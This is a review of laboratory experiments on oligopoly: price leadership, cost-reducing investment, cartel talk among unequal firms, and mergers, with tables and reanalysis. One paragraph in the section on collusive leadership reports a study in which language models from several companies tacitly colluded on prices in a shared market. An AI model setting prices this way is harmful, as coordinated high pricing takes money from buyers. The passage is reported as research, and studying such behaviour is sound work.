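| Experiment | Low-cost firm led | High-cost firm led | Both acted first | Both waited |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prices, new rival each round | 23% | 10% | 6% | 61% |
| Prices, same rival throughout | 44% | 5% | 8% | 43% |
| Quantities, new rival each round | 31% | 18% | 36% | 15% |

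Firms tended to wait when they set prices and to move early when they set quantities. This is consistent with people disliking to lead when they set prices and to follow when they set quantities.

The quantity experiment had 60 participants, half of whom played an ordinary Cournot market for comparison, and ran for 20 rounds. Both firms moved in the same period in 153 of 300 cases. Having lower costs did not make a firm the leader. Low-cost firms committed early more often than high-cost firms (201 times against 160), but the difference was not significant. When low-cost firms committed early, they produced 8.99 units on average, almost exactly the static Nash quantity, and they chose the leader's output of 13 only 16 times.

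The price experiment had 144 participants, including those in control markets without a choice of timing, and lasted 30 rounds. Low-cost firms were more willing to lead. Among pairs that stayed together, they priced first in 52 per cent of rounds, compared with 13 per cent for high-cost firms, although this comparison rests on only six pairs. But when rivals changed every round, low-cost firms earned less on average when they priced first (175) than when they followed (184) or when both firms waited (180). The only pair that colluded fully was one that stayed together. Its firms charged 21 and 23 in 21 rounds, and both waited until the second period to set their prices.

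### Large firms as price leaders

A difference in capacity gives a large firm a better reason to lead than a difference in costs does. In the earlier market with 300 buyers and capacities of 268 and 134, if the large firm announces a price of 100, the small firm can charge 99, sell all its units and earn about 13,300, compared with 8,300 in the static Nash equilibrium. The large firm loses nothing by leading, because it still earns its Nash profit of 16,600 from the remaining buyers. The average price rises from 83 to almost 100.

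The small firm would be a poor leader because it would have to charge about 62 to stop the large firm from undercutting it, and at that price it would earn only its Nash profit. When two firms have 201 units each, a firm that leads with a price of 100 earns 9,900 and its follower earns about 19,900, so both have a reason to wait for the other to lead.

Experimental results broadly fit this reasoning. In *Price leadership and firm size asymmetry*, Mago and Dechenaux (2009) let pairs of firms with limited capacity choose when to announce their prices. The large firm often led, though simultaneous announcements were also common. Both firms tended to wait when they were similar in size, and both often announced early when their sizes were very different. Prices were higher when firms announced in turn and when the size difference was large. In an earlier account of this research, *Essays on pricing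 in experimental duopoly markets*, Datta also reports that prices were close to the theoretical equilibrium when the large firm led.

Large firms rarely charged 100 in Fonseca and Normann's 2008 experiment, where both firms set prices at the same time. Announcing a price first may make the benefit of charging 100 easier to see. However, the pairs in Mago and Dechenaux's experiment chose their own timing, so those that took turns may have been more inclined to charge high prices anyway. The higher prices also don't depend on a threat of retaliation, so this kind of leadership is closer to a unilateral effect than to collusion.

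### Who should lead when firms collude

Retaliation becomes important when firms without capacity limits meet repeatedly. In *Price Leadership and Unequal Market Sharing*, Dijkstra (2015) tested a theory in which the follower alone decides whether collusion survives. The leader cannot gain by cutting its price, because the follower sees the cut and undercuts it in the same round. But the follower can undercut a high price and take the whole market before the leader can respond.

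In Dijkstra's market, production costs nothing and the firms' combined profit equals the price, which ranges from 3 to 12. The experimenter fixes how the firms divide the market when their prices are equal. A follower that undercuts 12 by one point earns 11 once, after which both firms charge 3. A follower with a third of the market therefore needs a discount factor of at least 0.70 to keep colluding. The minimum falls to 0.53 with half the market and 0.33 with two-thirds. In theory, collusion is most reliable when the leader has a small share and the follower a large one.

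Only part of this held in the laboratory. Pairs colluded least when the follower had the smaller share, but they colluded most when the shares were equal, which the theory does not predict. Dijkstra suggests that people may refuse an arrangement that gives the other firm much more. Having a leader produced more collusion than simultaneous pricing when the shares were equal or the follower's was larger. The evidence was mixed when the follower had the smaller share, the arrangement most like a dominant firm with a weaker rival.

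In the earlier experiments that Dijkstra reviews, taking turns in an order imposed by the experimenter increased collusion among firms that set prices and reduced it among firms that set quantities. The timing games showed the same difference.

A leader that tolerates slight undercutting can keep prices high, but its followers will earn more than it does. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) placed language models from four companies in the same price-setting market, with identical costs and no communication. Of the three models that colluded, Google's Gemini set the highest prices and earned the least when the models were mixed. The others charged a few cents less, and once prices had settled, Gemini responded to a new undercut only about one time in five.

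### Advantages that grow

In all these experiments, the leader's advantage stays the same however the firms behave. But in many industries, a firm that is ahead can use its profits or scale to get further ahead. *Self-Reinforcing Market Dominance* (Halbheer, Fehr and colleagues, 2008) tested whether the leader has a stronger incentive to do so.

Their 120 participants, students in Zurich, played in groups of six. Each firm could pay to reduce its unit cost, and the computer then calculated the profits from Cournot competition at the new costs. In this kind of market, a firm's profit before investment costs equals the square of its output. A cost reduction that raises output by one unit therefore adds 21 to this profit for a firm producing 10 units and 41 for a firm producing 20, so it is worth almost twice as much to the larger firm.

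Each unequal group had two leaders, two followers and two laggards. "Efficiency" in the table is how far a firm's starting unit cost was below a common reference level. The amounts are average investments in one set of markets where a firm's investment did not help its rivals.

| Firm | Starting efficiency | Joint-profit maximum | Static Nash equilibrium | Observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leader | 9.0 | 2.44 | 6.74 | 7.78 |
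| Follower | 6.5 | 1.19 | 5.74 | 6.36 |
| Laggard | 1.0 | 0.00 | 3.54 | 3.47 |
| Firm in an equal group | 5.5 | 0.86 | 5.34 | 5.70 |

Leaders invested the most, so the gap between leaders and laggards grew from 8 to about 12.3, slightly more than the 11.2 that theory predicts. Restraint here would mean investing less, because each firm's lower costs take sales from its rivals, but the groups showed none. Across all the markets, firms invested an average of 0.64 units more than the Nash level. This excess shrank from 0.81 to 0.47 when participants repeated the same roles.

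Inequality hardly changed average investment, which was 5.87 in these unequal groups and 5.70 in the equal ones. Theory predicts no difference, because the leaders' stronger incentive to invest offsets the laggards' weaker one. Inequality did change who invested, and so who would be ahead in any later round.

The efficiency gap grew much less in markets where knowledge spread, with each unit of a firm's investment also reducing every rival's cost by 0.6 units. Leaders still invested more than laggards, 4.36 compared with 2.08, but the gap widened only from 8 to 8.9. Investing above the Nash level was cooperative in these markets because it benefited the other firms.

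The experiment shows that a lead creates an incentive to extend it. It does not show that leads keep growing over time, because every game ended after one round of investment and participants then moved to a new role with new starting costs. Participants also could not choose their outputs, so they could not punish a firm that invested too much by sharply raising their own output.

### When the leader's share keeps rising

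Rosokha, Lyu and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of Political Inequality*, let advantages accumulate from round to round. They recruited 288 participants at Purdue University. A third played alone and the rest played in two-person teams. Each match had three players, each a person or a team, and after every round there was a 7/8 chance of another.

In each round, three players chose between a safe payoff of 60 and cooperating. When power was equal, a player who cooperated earned 110 if both others did too, 50 if only one did, and 40 if neither did. Players could then spend some of their earnings on a contest for power, which determined how cooperators would divide the gains in the next round.

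The experiment had two versions of this contest. In one, a player's power depended only on its share of the spending. In the other, the computer multiplied each player's spending by its current power, so the player already ahead got more power for the same spending. Rosokha and colleagues call this an incumbency advantage.

The incumbency advantage compounds. Suppose all three players start with equal power, and one then spends 15 in every round while the others spend 10. Without the advantage, the bigger spender would have 43 per cent of the power after every round. With it, that player has 43 per cent after the first round, 53 per cent after the second and 63 per cent after the third. After six rounds, the other two have less than 8 per cent each.

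At that point, they no longer gain by cooperating. Cooperating costs a player about 20, and the total gain when all three cooperate is about 214, so a player needs nearly a tenth of the power to cover its cost. The leader cannot continue with just one partner, because two cooperators produce a total gain of only about 20. A leader that takes too much therefore ends the arrangement from which it earned the most.

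Among people who played alone, cooperation was 22 percentage points lower with an incumbency advantage. The estimated difference was 18 points in the first round of a match and 27 points from the fifth round onwards, and cooperation tended towards zero as matches went on. For two-person teams, the same estimates imply a difference of only about 9 points. Teams cooperated less than individuals even without an incumbency advantage, so their cooperation had less room to fall.

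Incumbency does not explain all of the breakdown in cooperation. Among individuals playing without it, cooperation in the first round of a match rose from 58 to 87 per cent over ten matches, but average cooperation across all rounds fell from 58 to 48 per cent because players cooperated less in later rounds. Across all versions, a player cooperated again 81 per cent of the time after all three had cooperated. If the three decided independently, full cooperation would survive to the next round only about half the time. After all three had defected, a player defected again 97 per cent of the time.

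### Starting and continuing

An experiment on sharing ideas found the opposite pattern, with inequality making cooperation harder to start but not noticeably harder to continue. In *When Goliath Shares with David*, Ganglmair and Holcomb (2026) studied two competitors who take turns. On each turn, a player has a 90 per cent chance of getting a new idea and, if one arrives, decides whether to share it. Players profit from holding more ideas, and also from holding more than their rival. The exchange ends as soon as a player gets no idea or keeps one secret.

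One player starts with more ideas and must first decide whether to share all of them. The table shows the value of each choice under the experiment's settings when the rival starts with none. The value of sharing assumes that both players share every later idea.

| Ideas at the start | Value of keeping them | Expected value of sharing them |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.48 |
| 2 | 0.44 | 0.52 |
| 3 | 0.58 | 0.54 |

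A player with one or two ideas should share, and a player with three should not. But once the player with more ideas has shared, both hold the same ideas. Each later decision puts only one idea at stake, so the size of the starting gap in ideas should not affect whether they continue.

Ganglmair and Holcomb tested this with 118 students at the University of Texas at Dallas, who met a new partner in each match. They also ran versions in which the second player started only one idea behind, to separate the effect of the gap from the effect of the number of ideas at stake.

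| Starting ideas | Gap | Better-endowed players who shared at the start |
|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 1 | 79.6% |
| 2 and 0 | 2 | 79.3% |
| 3 and 2 | 1 | 94.7% |
| 3 and 0 | 3 | 64.4% |

A gap of two made no difference, while a gap of three reduced sharing by 30 points. The size of this drop is uncertain because each version used a single session of 22 or 24 people. The two versions with a gap of one differ by 15 points, so the comparison group with three ideas may have been unusually willing to share. A test that allows for group members influencing each other gives p = 0.056.

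The players who held back had more to give up, and most were reluctant to share in general. When the gap was three, 37 per cent of these reluctant players shared at the start, compared with about 90 per cent of the others. Players who thought their partner 10 percentage points more likely to reciprocate were about 5 percentage points more likely to share at the start.

Once an exchange had started, the initial gap did not predict who would end it. The best predictor by far was what a player currently expected of the partner. Ganglmair and Holcomb acknowledge that the comparison is selective, because many reluctant players never started when the gap was large. They argue that this makes their test more demanding, but it seems to make it less so, because removing the players most likely to defect would help hide any effect of a large gap on defection. They also found no effect of the gap after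 adjusting for each player's general willingness to share, which is better evidence for their conclusion.

Even so, the result applies to an advantage that disappears with the first act of cooperation. In the contest for power, cooperation left the advantage in place and gave the leader more money to extend it. This may be why cooperation was difficult at the start in one experiment and became more difficult over time in the other. An unequal group is therefore most likely to follow a leader when doing so immediately raises the followers' profits and does not enlarge the lead, as when a large firm announces a high price and its rivals can sell out just below it. When followers must cut their own output, as in a Cournot market, or the leader must surrender a valuable advantage before anyone reciprocates, one side has good reason not to start cooperating.

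## Does talking let unequal firms agree, and who gains?

Unequal firms that can talk freely usually restrict competition, and the high-cost firm tends to gain more than its rival. In Fischer and Normann's experiment, Cournot pairs stayed close to the static Nash equilibrium when they could not talk. When they could, the high-cost firms gained at the expense of the low-cost ones. Fischer's earlier account of the experiment, in *Essays on Repeated Strategic Interactions and the Organization of Multinational Firms*, adds that talking raised the pairs' joint profits above the Nash level and that nearly all of the gain went to the high-cost firm.

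### Agreements that cost the low-cost firm money

Martin and colleagues chose a family of Cournot markets that includes the ones in this experiment and the earlier example, in which the price is 91 minus total output and the firms' unit costs are 13 and 25. The table shows what each firm in that example would earn under three possible agreements. All three cut total output from 48 to 36, which raises the price from 43 to 55. They differ only in how the firms divide production.

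| Arrangement | Low-cost firm: output, profit | High-cost firm: output, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Static Nash equilibrium | 30, 900 | 18, 324 |
| Low-cost firm keeps its Nash profit | 21.4, 900 | 14.6, 437 |
| Equal outputs | 18, 756 | 18, 540 |
| Equal profits | 15, 630 | 21, 630 |

With equal outputs, joint profit is 72 higher than in the Nash equilibrium, but the high-cost firm gains 216 and the low-cost firm loses 144. The low-cost firm would lose at any other price too, since the most it can earn from half the sales is 761, less than in the Nash equilibrium. The same problem arises with all six unequal cost pairs in the main simulations by Martin and colleagues, even the most similar pair, 16 and 22. A threat to return to the Nash outputs cannot hold a low-cost firm to such an agreement, because the firm would earn more if its rival carried out the threat.

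In Fischer's account, the equal split was the only bargaining solution that predicted the outcomes satisfactorily. The published article omits this exception and concludes that bargaining solutions do not predict them well. Equal relative gains and the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution both give each firm more than its Nash profit, so neither can explain why low-cost firms lost by talking.

One possible explanation is that the players did not use the Nash profits as their starting point. Martin and colleagues also consider a harsher form of disagreement, in which a firm's rival produces as much as it can. If both firms expected to earn nothing without an agreement, the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution in the example would give them 755 and 541, almost exactly what they earn with equal outputs. But pairs that could not talk settled near the Nash equilibrium rather than producing as much as they could,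 so the low-cost firm had little reason to fear this. A simpler explanation is that an equal division is easy to propose and defend in conversation. The low-cost firm's best counterargument is that it would earn more under competition, but the player has to work out the competitive profits before making it.

### Earned and assigned advantages

A player who receives low costs by chance may find it hard to argue for a larger share. Fischer and Normann therefore also ran a version in which players competed in a contest for the low-cost role. Low-cost firms earned more in this version than when the role was assigned at random. Fischer reports that firms with earned roles often colluded by producing equal amounts.

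In the example, moving from equal profits to equal outputs raises the low-cost firm's profit from 630 to 756. With equal outputs, that firm keeps the benefit of its lower unit cost but gives up the larger sales it would have under competition. Players may have felt that the winner of a contest deserved that benefit. The contest could also have put more capable players in the low-cost role, and they might have bargained better regardless of how they got the cost advantage.

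Real firms often owe their low costs to investment or experience, so the version with a contest is probably closer to most industries. Experiments that assign roles at random may therefore exaggerate how much an efficient firm would concede. Even so, the low-cost firm in the example would earn 16 per cent less than its Nash profit if the firms produced equal amounts.

### Announcing a price

Talking might help firms collude because they can propose a price, discuss how to divide sales, and reassure each other that they will keep their word. Harrington and colleagues separated price proposals from the rest in the full version of their experiment, published in 2016, which had 242 Chapman University students in 101 groups.

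Some groups could not communicate. In others, the firms could each announce one price simultaneously before every period, but did not have to charge it. The remaining groups could chat online for 60 seconds before every period about anything except their identities and payments outside the laboratory. Every firm chose a price and the most units it would sell, so it could deliberately leave customers to a rival.

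The market was the one described earlier, in which a firm's first few units cost 10 each and the rest cost 54. In an unequal pair, the low-cost firm had 18 cheap units and the high-cost firm had 6. In the other markets, two, three or four equal firms shared the same total of 24. The static Nash price was about 54 and the joint-profit-maximising price was 102. The table shows average prices in periods 21 to 40, with the number of groups in brackets.

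| Market | No communication | Price announcements | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equal firms | 69.5 (12) | 79.5 (12) | 98.9 (12) |
| Two unequal firms | 63.0 (13) | 70.6 (12) | 99.5 (12) |
| Three equal firms | 56.3 (8) | 57.7 (8) | Not run |
| Four equal firms | Not run | 59.2 (6) | 93.4 (6) |

Announcements hardly affected prices when there were three firms. With two firms, a firm that announces a high price only has to convince one rival that it will charge that price. With three, one rival may believe the announcement but doubt that the other does, and then it has no reason to raise its own price.

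When they could make announcements, five of the 12 equal pairs settled on identical high prices, while another five stayed near the competitive price apart from some failed attempts to raise it. Unequal pairs also charged more when they could make announcements, but the two firms charged the same price in only 2.9 of the last 20 periods on average, compared with 9.0 for equal pairs.

Counting identical prices could miss other forms of collusion, such as taking turns or dividing sales unequally, so Harrington and colleagues also looked for pairs whose combined profit was high and steady. A third of the equal pairs with announcements had higher and steadier combined profits than any equal pair without them. None of the unequal pairs stood out in this way.

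The conclusion that announcements help only equal pairs to collude is more about stability than average prices. When each pair is treated as one observation, announcements raised prices significantly for unequal pairs (p = 0.017) but not for equal ones (p = 0.273), whose results varied much more. With announcements, equal and unequal pairs differed significantly in how often the two firms in a pair charged the same price (p = 0.048), but not in average price (p = 0.419). Unequal pairs may have charged more with announcements because they kept trying to collude and failing.

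Firms that exchange only prices cannot arrange how much each will sell. At a price of 102, buyers want 48 units, and the high-cost firm can make 60 per cent of these sales only if the low-cost firm limits itself to 19. The two firms could still have charged 102 and sold 24 units each. This would have raised the low-cost firm's profit from 792 in the Nash equilibrium to 1,944, and the high-cost firm's from 264 to 1,416. Unequal pairs did not settle on this arrangement either.

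Harrington and colleagues acknowledge that this does not match some real industries. Airlines differ far more than the firms in the experiment, yet they appear to have used advance price announcements successfully. An experiment that let firms announce quantities, or how they would respond to each other, might produce results closer to those in real industries.

### What the pairs agreed in chat

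When firms could chat, unequal pairs charged as much as equal ones. Neither kind of pair colluded fully from the start. Prices averaged about 83 in the first 20 periods and 99 in the next 20.

The average price slightly overstates the unequal pairs' success. One pair took turns selling at 145, a price at which only five buyers buy. The low-cost firm in this pair averaged 335 per period, less than half its Nash profit. Without this pair, the average price falls from 99.5 to 95.5. Across all 12 pairs, chat moved the price about 95 per cent of the way from the Nash level to the joint-profit maximum, but combined profit only 75 per cent of the way.

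Seven unequal pairs settled on a common price close to 102 and divided sales in different ways. The table shows how three bargaining solutions would divide the market at that price.

| Division | Low-cost firm: units, profit | High-cost firm: units, profit |
|---|---|---|
| Equal relative gains | 36, 2,520 | 12, 840 |
| Kalai-Smorodinsky | 24, 1,944 | 24, 1,416 |
| Equal split of profits | 18.5, 1,680 | 29.5, 1,680 |

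Three of the seven pairs sold about equal amounts, as the Kalai-Smorodinsky solution implies. In two others, the low-cost firm accepted about 40 per cent of sales, which gave the firms almost equal profits (1,629 and 1,601 in one pair, 1,603 and 1,640 in the other). The last two pairs fell between these two outcomes. No pair came near the equal relative gains solution, which is the only one of the three solutions that gives the low-cost firm more than half of the sales.

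The incentive to cheat does not explain why the pairs avoided that division. If cheating led to a permanent return to a price of 54, the high-cost firm would need a discount factor of at least about 0.75 to keep to equal relative gains, and the low-cost firm would need about 0.61 to keep to the equal split. The continuation probability was 0.8, which is high enough for both. In their 2013 working paper, Harrington and colleagues suggest that firms may care about relative profits, and that a firm may reject an agreement under which it earns much less than its rival.

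The 2016 paper also describes a punishment that would require a larger share for the high-cost firm. A firm that cheats sells nothing for one period while its rival serves the market at a price of 54, and then collusion resumes. The high-cost firm has only six cheap units and loses little by sitting out a period, so it needs a larger share of the collusive sales to keep it from cheating. With this punishment, the low-cost firm's share must be between about 40 and 50 per cent. Most of the seven pairs were in or close to this range, so their market shares alone cannot show whether they were motivated by fairness or by the need to deter cheating.

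Other pairs reached agreements that they could not have arranged by announcing prices. In one, the high-cost firm charged 82 and limited itself to 42 units, which left the low-cost firm 18 customers at a price of 90. The low-cost firm could make exactly 18 units cheaply, and both firms earned 1,440 per period. Each could have earned 1,680 by charging 102 and dividing the sales differently.

Another pair took turns, with one firm charging 102 while the other stayed out of the market. Taking turns lowers joint profit here because the idle firm's low-cost units go unused. Even with perfect rotation, the pair would have earned a combined 2,832 per period, compared with 3,360 if both had sold at 102. In a Cournot market with unequal costs, however, taking turns can raise profits.

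High-cost firms again gained more than low-cost firms, but in this experiment both gained. Across all 12 pairs, average profit with chat was 1,498 for low-cost firms (706 above their Nash profit) and 1,289 for high-cost firms (1,025 above theirs). The result probably differs from the Cournot experiment's because both firms paid 54 for their last unit. Moving a sale from one firm to the other therefore did not reduce their combined profit, whereas in the Cournot market it does. The low-cost firm could make a concession and still earn much more than under competition.

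Harrington and colleagues also conclude that adding chat to announcements raises prices more when firms are unequal. In their regression, the increase is 28.7 points for unequal pairs and 19.4 for equal ones, a statistically significant difference. But the regression overstates the certainty of this result because it counts every period as a separate observation, although prices within a pair are closely related. If each pair's average counts as one observation, the published standard deviations imply a standard error of about 8.5 points for this nine-point difference. The larger increase for four equal firms, 34 points, is uncertain for the same reason. The evidence that chat produces high prices in all these markets is much stronger than the evidence that it raises prices most beyond announcements where firms are unequal or numerous.

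### When talking is risky

Participants in these experiments could talk for free, while real firms that discuss prices risk fines and prosecution. That risk does not necessarily make the agreements firms reach less effective. Some experimenters have charged participants for each message or randomly penalized groups that agreed to communicate. Harrington and colleagues reviewed this work and conclude that costly communication tends to raise prices. Firms may take an agreement more seriously if they have paid or taken a risk to make it. But higher prices among firms that talk do not show how many firms would choose to talk.

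That choice depends on what firms can earn without talking. Fonseca, Li and Normann (2018), in *Why Factors Facilitating Collusion May Not Predict Cartel Occurrence*, compared Cournot markets of two, four and six firms with and without written communication. They argue that firms may be less inclined to form a cartel in markets where all collusion is easier, because tacit collusion already brings them higher profits. By the same reasoning, unequal firms that cannot collude tacitly might have more reason than equal firms to risk talking.

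However, both firms have to expect a gain, and that depends on how they will divide it. In the Cournot market with costs of 13 and 25, the best agreement for a pair facing equal fines would raise each firm's profit by about 66 per period. Two identical firms with costs of 19, which would produce the same total output as the unequal pair in the Nash equilibrium, could each gain 72. The unequal firms could therefore tolerate almost as large a fine as the identical firms if they divided the gain evenly.

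Suppose each firm expects fines to cost it an average of 50 per period. Under equal relative gains, the high-cost firm gains only 38 before fines and would refuse to take part. With equal outputs, the low-cost firm loses 144 even without a fine. If a low-cost firm expects the conversation to end in an equal division, it does better not to start one. In the laboratory, the experimenter opened the chat window whether or not both firms would have risked talking. The experiments are therefore better evidence of what unequal firms can agree on once they are talking than of how often they would form a cartel.

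## What happens to prices after a merger in the laboratory?

A merger lets two firms legally stop competing with each other. Unlike members of a cartel, they do not have to trust each other to keep an agreement, because one owner now decides for both. Prices may then rise without any collusion (unilateral effects) or because the merger makes collusion easier (coordinated effects). According to the survey *Merger policy* (2009), very few experiments had studied mergers explicitly by then. In the main ones, the experimenter decided which firms merged.

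### The merger paradox

Standard theory implies that many mergers in Cournot markets lower the merging firms' combined profit, as Salant, Switzer and Reynolds pointed out in 1983. Suppose the price equals 1 minus total output and production costs nothing. In the static Nash equilibrium, each of n equal firms produces 1/(n + 1), sells at a price of 1/(n + 1) and earns 1/(n + 1)². When there are three firms, two of them together earn 2/16. If those two merge, only two firms remain, and the merged firm earns 1/9, which is 11 per cent less.

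The table shows the same merger in the earlier Cournot example, where the price is 81 minus total output and each unit costs 1.

| Static Nash equilibrium | Before the merger | After the merger |
|---|---|---|
| Output of the merging firms | 40 | 26.7 |
| Output of the outsider | 20 | 26.7 |
| Price | 21 | 27.7 |
| Profit of the merging firms | 800 | 711 |
| Profit of the outsider | 400 | 711 |

If the outsider kept making 20 units, the merger would be profitable, because the merged firm would cut its output to 30 and earn 900. But the outsider does best to respond by expanding, and the merged firm then does best to cut further. Salant and colleagues showed that, in a market like this, a merger is profitable only if it includes at least 80 per cent of the firms. A merger of two firms is therefore profitable only if it creates a monopoly.

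### Why merged firms produced more than predicted

In *The Merger Paradox and why Aspiration Levels Let it Fail*, Huck, Konrad and colleagues (2007) imposed two-firm mergers on Cournot markets that began with three or four firms. Total output was close to the Nash prediction, but the merged firms produced significantly more than their competitors, so merging did not lose them money.

In the example above, a small shift in output is enough to produce this result. If total output is at its new Nash level of 53.3 but the merged firm makes 30 units instead of 26.7, it earns 800, the same as the two firms earned together before the merger. The outsider makes 23.3 units and earns 622, still much more than the 400 it earned before.

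Huck and colleagues explain the result by aspiration levels, meaning that participants try to keep the income they are used to. In the example, each of the merging participants earned 400 before the merger. If they share the merged firm's Nash profit, each gets only 356, so they have a reason to try for more. The outsider's Nash profit has risen by 78 per cent, so it can accept less than that and still earn more than before. The merged firm also has little to lose by continuing to produce 40 units, because the outsider's best reply would then be 20 and everyone would earn the same as before the merger.

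Huck and colleagues tested this explanation with control treatments and report that the same logic applies when a new firm enters a market. In the example, entry into a two-firm market would reduce each established firm's Nash profit from 711 to 400. The established firms would then try to protect their old incomes, while the newcomer has no earlier income in that market to protect. Taken alone, the entry result could also come from habit, since people who are slow to change their output would make the same choices. To distinguish habit from aspirations, an experiment must change what participants are used to earning without changing what they are used to producing.

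Total output was close to the Nash level, so the price effect of these mergers appears to be unilateral. There is no sign that having fewer firms led to collusion, even though pairs of equal firms in other Cournot experiments often collude to some extent. A merged firm and an outsider have different histories, and perhaps different ideas of what they should earn, which could make it harder for them to agree to restrict output.

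Wellford had earlier found no significant price rise in Cournot markets where two of five equal firms merged. Participants knew the demand for the product but not their rivals' profits, and they had taken part in similar markets before. Prices stayed between the competitive and Nash levels, and firms that cut output in one period generally raised it again in the next. A merger from five firms to four is a weak test, because it raises the Nash price by only 2.7 points in the example above, compared with 6.7 points for a merger from three to two. When the merged firm gained economies of scale, markets became significantly more competitive and buyers benefited.

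### Market power without a merger

Mergers are more likely to be profitable when firms set prices, because rivals tend to follow a price increase. *Market Power and Mergers in Laboratory Markets with Posted Prices* (Davis and Holt, 1994) separated the effect of market power in such a market from that of the number of sellers. It used three treatments with the same total supply, demand and competitive price.

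The first treatment divided capacity among five sellers so that the competitive price was a static Nash equilibrium. The second moved capacity between the five sellers, which made it profitable for some of them to charge more than the competitive price. The third merged the three smallest sellers without changing market power.

The table illustrates these steps with a different set of capacities. As in the earlier capacity markets, 300 buyers will each pay up to 100, and production costs nothing. "Protected buyers" are those whom a largest firm's rivals cannot serve. Their number determines the lowest price worth charging.

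| Capacities | Protected buyers of a largest firm | Lowest price worth charging | Concentration index |
|---|---|---|---|
| 84, 84, 84, 84, 84 | 0 | 0 | 2,000 |
| 150, 150, 40, 40, 40 | 30 | 20 | 2,820 |
| 150, 150, 120 | 30 | 20 | 3,370 |

With five equal firms, any four can serve all the buyers, so a firm that raises its price above zero sells nothing. Moving capacity to two of the firms gives each of them 30 protected buyers, whom the other firms lack the capacity to serve. Merging the three small firms adds about 540 points to the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, but the two large firms can still serve all 300 buyers, so the merged firm has no protected buyers.

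The transfer of capacity raised prices in every session, but Davis and Holt found that the merger had little further effect. The merger left short-run incentives unchanged, so a further rise would have suggested that three sellers collude more easily than five. The experiment therefore separates the effect of short-run incentives from that of collusion, and it provides little evidence that the merger made collusion easier.

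The price rise after the transfer of capacity is harder to classify because some of it may have come from collusion. Davis, Korenok and Reilly (2007), in *Re-matching, Information and Sequencing Effects in Posted Offer Markets*, cite the experiment as one in which sellers with market power charged more than the average Nash price. Market power may also depend on how tight capacity is. Wellford compared a 1991 study by Davis and Holt, with markets of three and five sellers, to an earlier one in which sellers failed to use their market power. The main difference she identified was that the earlier markets had spare capacity at the competitive price.

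### From four sellers to two

Davis and Wilson (2006), in *Strategic Buyers, Horizontal Mergers and Synergies*, studied mergers that increase market power. They cite Davis and Holt's experiment as evidence that sellers exploit the power a merger creates, although the power in that experiment came from a transfer of capacity rather than a merger. Their own design tests this more directly.

Each of the 40 markets lasted 50 periods and began with four equal sellers. Each seller could supply two units at a cost of $2 each, and buyers would pay up to $6 each for a total of seven units. These were laboratory dollars, each worth ten cents. A seller who charged $6 was sure to sell one unit if the buyers bought everything they wanted, because the other three sellers could supply only six units.

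In 30 of the markets, a monitor announced after period 25 that the sellers had merged in pairs. One member of each pair then set the price for all four units, while the other watched and received half the profit. A merged firm was sure to sell three of its four units at $6, so it had less reason to compete for the last one. In the static Nash equilibrium, sellers choose prices at random, and the mergers raise the median price from $4.43 to $5.43. The other ten markets kept four sellers throughout.

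In half the markets, a computer bought the cheapest units first and never refused a price of $6 or less. In the other half, two participants acted as the buyers. The table shows medians across markets. The change is the median of the changes in individual markets, so it can differ from the difference between the two price columns.

| Buyers | Sellers after period 25 | Markets | Price, periods 16–25 | Price, periods 41–50 | Change |
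|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer | Two | 15 | $4.95 | $5.53 | +$0.43 |
| Computer | Four | 5 | $4.75 | $4.59 | +$0.04 |
| People | Two | 15 | $3.99 | $3.94 | −$0.09 |
| People | Four | 5 | $4.56 | $4.46 | −$0.10 |

With computerised buyers, prices rose in 13 of the 15 markets with mergers, and the typical rise was significantly larger than in markets without mergers. But it was less than half the predicted rise of one dollar, partly because the four sellers were charging more than the Nash price before the merger.

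The two benchmarks help separate unilateral from coordinated effects. On the index of collusion, the median price was 33 per cent of the way from the Nash price to $6 before the mergers and 18 per cent afterwards. Prices rose because the Nash price rose, while collusion, if anything, declined. The theory of collusion with limited capacity also predicts a decline, since the minimum discount factor needed to sustain collusion doubles from 0.25 to 0.50. But the index would also fall if participants did not collude at all and responded too little to their new market power. The experiment gives good evidence of a unilateral effect and no evidence that the mergers made collusion easier, but it cannot show that they made collusion harder.

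Only five of the markets with computerised buyers had mergers without cost savings. Their median price was already $5.50 before the mergers, higher than the Nash median for two sellers, and prices typically rose by 25 cents afterwards. The evidence for a price increase is therefore stronger for all 15 mergers together than for mergers that only reduce the number of sellers.

### Cost savings and powerful buyers

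Firms that want to merge often promise lower costs. In five of the markets with computerised buyers, each merged firm's fixed costs fell by $4.50 per period. In another five, its unit cost fell from $2 to $0.71, a saving of about the same size. In theory, a fixed cost has no effect on a firm's best price, while the lower unit cost should reduce the median Nash price by 19 cents.

The savings in fixed costs did not lower prices. In the markets where the merger reduced unit costs, the price afterwards was $5.04, significantly less than the $5.80 in the other ten markets. But sellers in those markets had also charged less before the merger ($4.50 compared with $5.42), when all the markets were still identical. Their prices then rose by 52 cents, compared with 26 cents in the other markets. The lower price after the merger is therefore weak evidence that the savings in unit costs restrained prices,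 as Davis and Wilson partly acknowledge.

Merging firms sometimes also argue that large customers will force them to pass on their savings. Four leading US drug wholesalers argued this when they proposed two mergers in the late 1990s, even though their expected savings were in fixed costs. In another case, a court allowed a merger of milk producers partly because three customers bought 90 per cent of the milk.

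The human buyers in the experiment had a similar kind of power. Each wanted three or four units per period, knew the sellers' costs, and could refuse a profitable purchase in the hope of getting a lower price later. Prices were significantly lower than with computerised buyers both before and after the mergers, and in nine of the 15 markets where sellers merged, prices fell after the merger. The buyers' refusals made both the unilateral and the coordinated effects of a merger hard to detect, because the Nash prices are calculated as if buyers never refuse.

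This power reduced the total gains from trade. Buyers and sellers together obtained only 82 to 85 per cent of the possible gains, compared with practically all of them when a computer did the buying. Of the 80 sellers who faced human buyers, 24 made a loss over the session. Results varied widely among groups of buyers. Some refused more than a fifth of the units and still paid high prices, while others refused very few and paid low ones.

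In half of the ten markets with human buyers and cost savings, prices fell by more than 75 cents after the mergers, which suggests that some buyers captured the savings. However, the experimenters did not let sellers post prices that were certain to lose money, so the minimum price fell to $2.38 in mergers with savings but stayed at $3.51 in mergers without them. Two of the five markets without savings ended within ten cents of their minimum, so prices there had little room to fall further. Although the rules allowed lower prices in the markets with savings, prices after the mergers were not significantly lower there than in the markets without savings.

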